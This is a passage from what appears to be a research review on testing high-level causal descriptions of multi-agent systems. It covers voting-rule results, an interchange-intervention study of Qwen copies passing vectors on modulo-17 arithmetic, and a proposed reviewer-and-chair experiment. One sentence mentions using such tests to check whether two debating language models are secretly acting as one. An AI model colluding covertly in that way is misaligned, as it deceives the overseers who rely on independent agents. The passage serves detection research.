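| Payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

For the first rule, the high-level model is exactly right by construction. The second result is more informative, since nobody knew beforehand whether a country that follows its median voter would behave like one agent. Even the flexible map couldn't make the high-level model fit the third case, which somewhat weakens the objection. However, the high-level model predicted a single value for an outcome that depended on a random draw, so the test doesn't show whether a probabilistic model of each country would have matched the distribution. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application, such as checking whether two debating models are secretly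 acting as one.

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) uses interchange interventions between language models. Four copies of a small Qwen model work in sequence on arithmetic modulo 17. The first copy reads a starting number, and each of the others can apply one operation. Each copy passes two vectors to the next, and according to the high-level description, these vectors carry the running result. For example, if the task is to start with 5, triple it and add 4, the running result after the first operation is 15 and the answer is 2. If the vectors passed after the first operation are replaced with vectors from a different problem that had also reached 15, the answer should stay at 2. If the replacements come from a problem that had reached 10, the answer should change to 14.

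In the six systems that Marincat tested in this way, each copy could see only its own part of the problem. Swaps between problems with the same running result preserved the answer in 94% to 100% of cases, and swaps between problems with different results pushed the answer towards the predicted one. In another system, every copy could see the whole problem. This system solved 84% of the new three-operation problems and needed the vectors to do so, but its vectors didn't work in other problems, even when the running result was the same. The description was therefore wrong for this system, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

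Marincat chose the six systems after seeing the main results, and the experiment as a whole narrowly failed its preregistered criteria, with a median accuracy of 0.6988 on three-operation problems instead of the required 0.70. The copies also learned to communicate during training on this one task, so the result may not apply to agents that write ordinary text. In a related test, part of their study of diffusion models, Gazzaev and colleagues replaced one fact in a table and kept the first agent's context the same, to see whether the final answer reflected the new fact.

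### A first experiment with text

The reviewers and the chair would make a good first experiment because researchers can write the true rule into the chair's instructions. They could list several rival descriptions in advance, such as a majority vote, approval by reviewers 1 and 2, or a chair that ignores the reviews and judges the paper itself. The chair might not always follow its instructions, so they would first have to measure how often it does.

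The swapped reviews have to fit the paper the chair is judging. A rejection copied from a run about another paper might criticise a proof that this paper doesn't contain, and the chair might disregard it for that reason. To avoid this, each paper could have a sound version and a version with a planted error. The reviewers would then write approvals and rejections about nearly the same text, and the chair would read a neutral summary that fits both versions. With 800 verdicts, 100 for each of the eight vote patterns, the standard error for each pattern would be at most five percentage points.

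The researchers would also need to swap approvals for other approvals, shuffle the order of the messages and change any shared files. They should then test whichever description survives on new papers and with reviewers that run on a different model. Finally, they could repeat the procedure with a chair that accepts papers at random. If the majority account still passes, the test is too lenient, just as IIA was for the untrained Pythia models.
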